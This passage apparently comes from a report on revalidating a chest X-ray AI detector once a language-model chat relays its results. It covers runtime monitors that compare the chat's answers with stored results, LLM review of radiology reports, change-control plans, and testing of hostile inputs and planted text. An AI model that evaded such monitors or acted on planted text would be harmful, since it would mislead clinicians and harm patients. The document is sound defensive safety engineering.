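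After release, software can compare every answer from the chat with the stored result. Habli and colleagues describe designs in which a monitor watches an AI component and switches to a simpler system if performance drops. They note that this is hard for an image classifier, because nobody knows the right answer while it is running. Monitoring how the chat relays the result is much easier, because the right answer is the stored result and the original flag can serve as the fallback. The comparison software can misread sentences such as "no convincing sign of a collapse", so the developer should have the chat also return a simple "positive" or "negative" and measure the software's errors.

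The hospital also has to monitor the detector itself, because a change such as a new X-ray machine could make it less accurate. It can do this by comparing the detector's results with radiologists' reports. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on a commercial detector of bleeding inside the skull, which had flagged 1,469 of 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals. Nine language models read the conclusion of each radiologist's report and decided whether it described a bleed.

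Two radiologists then reviewed 1,726 of the reports, mostly cases where the detector disagreed with the consensus of the language models. In 14% of these, the wording was too ambiguous or incomplete for the radiologists to decide whether there was a bleed. On the rest, the best single model, Llama 3.3, caught 85% of the reported bleeds and correctly classified 72% of the reports without one. The smallest model did no better than guessing. Many models also counted swelling or bleeding on the scalp as bleeding inside the skull, apparently because the prompt didn't explain the difference clearly.

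These figures describe mostly difficult cases, so the models were probably much more accurate overall. Flanders and colleagues describe an earlier study by Rohren and colleagues that used GPT-4o to read reports from 332,809 head scans. A manual check of 200 scans found that GPT-4o had missed one bleed when reading the reports, and found no ambiguous wording. But the detector had flagged all 200 scans, so the check couldn't show how many bleeds the detector missed.

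The choice of language models also changed how good the detector appeared. Its agreement with the reports, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.52 when GPT-4o read them and 0.57 when all nine models voted. A hospital that changed the models it used to check the detector could mistake that difference for a change in the detector. If it kept the same models, it could spot a trend in the detector's performance even if the models were imperfect.

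The radiologists could see the detector's result when they wrote their reports, which may have made the detector look better than it was. For the chest X-ray product, the hospital could ask radiologists to read a small random share of scans before they see any AI result. These reports would give a fairer measure, but those patients would face a short delay.

Doctors may also change how they use the tool. Participants in MHRA's workshops expected users to check outputs less carefully as they came to trust a tool, and suggested tracking how long people spend on review. If doctors open the X-ray itself less often after three months with the chat, the result of the original user study may no longer hold.

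For claim 7, the developer has to list the changes that trigger a retest. A new language model is an obvious one. A new prompt or source of documents also belongs on the list, because Wind and colleagues found that the conditions of use, such as the evidence a model received, explained more of the variation in safety than the model family did. Changes to the workflow around the chat belong there too. A company in MHRA's programme considered gradually removing the step in which a clinician confirms each result, which could change the risk even if the model stayed the same.

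MHRA also describes a predetermined change control plan for Safe Summarisation, an NHS tool that drafts discharge summaries. The plan covers changes to the prompt, the reference data and the underlying model, and blocks any change that misses its thresholds. The chat could use the same kind of plan, with claims 2 to 6 as the tests. NHS Digital says the manufacturer and the hospital must agree who monitors the product and who manages changes, since the manufacturer isn't always on site.

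### The list for the other arrangements

Every arrangement needs claims 5 and 7. The table shows how the other claims change.

| Claim | Input collector | Result explainer | Tool-calling agent | Replacement model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Image unaltered | Also test every value the chat collects | Original test still holds | Test | Test |
| 2. Right model runs | Original test still holds | Original test still holds | Test | No separate detector to call |
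| 3. Faithful relay | Not needed if a fixed screen gives the result | Test | Test | No stored result, so a new accuracy study |
| 4. Nothing outside scope | Test the chat's questions and remarks | Test | Test | Test across everything it might report |
| 6. Hostile inputs | Test text from users and documents | Test whatever the language model receives | Test every input and tool result | Test the image as well |

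The list of things a revalidation must show is shortest for the result explainer, because the old software still runs the detector and stores the result. An input collector can be nearly as simple to revalidate, but every value it extracts needs its own error rate, as the insulin app showed.

The safety case for the replacement model appears to need fewer claims, but it can't reuse the detector's accuracy results, so the developer needs a new study with expert diagnoses. If the two models disagree on 10% of scans with a collapsed lung, showing that the new one is at most 3 percentage points less sensitive takes about 870 such scans, compared with the 242 in VUNO's test.

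### Can anyone test an open-ended chat?

Doctors can type anything, so no set of conversations will cover every input. The original detector's developer also tested only a sample of X-rays and assumed that later patients would be similar. A sample of conversations supports the same kind of conclusion, a limit on the average error rate for conversations like those in the test.

The assumption is weaker for a chat, because users change their habits. They may start with short questions about one scan and later paste in whole case histories. Real conversations from the shadow deployment make a better sample than invented ones, and the developer should compare later conversations with them. Restricting the system also helps. If the chat answers only questions about collapsed lungs and fixed code outputs the result, the answer can go wrong in far fewer ways, even though doctors can still type anything.

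The objection is much stronger for a replacement model that discusses any finding. Such a model has no narrow set of correct answers and no stored result, and an average error rate can hide a rare but dangerous kind of mistake. Current methods may support only a limited claim for this product, such as use by radiologists who also read every scan.

A second objection is that most of this testing is unnecessary if the screen always shows the raw result. Suppose the original software displays "Collapsed lung: POSITIVE" in a fixed panel above the chat, and the language model can't change or cover it. The doctor still has the validated result, whatever appears in the chat.

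This is a good argument, and a developer should probably start with such a panel. The developer could then reuse most of the original evidence, and relay errors and planted text would do less damage. The panel could also justify a looser limit for claim 3. If doctors notice nine out of ten contradictions between the panel and the chat, a relay error rate of 1% would mislead them in 0.1% of cases. The developer would then need about 300 clean trials for each kind of result instead of 3,000.

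But the saving depends on doctors noticing the contradictions, and only a study with users can measure that. The study would have to include conversations in which the researchers make the chat contradict the panel. Doctors may read the panel carefully during the study and hardly look at it six months later, so the hospital would need to repeat the measurement. The panel also can't help if the detector never ran, if the panel shows another patient's scan, or if the chat correctly reports the collapsed lung and then advises the doctor to send the patient home.
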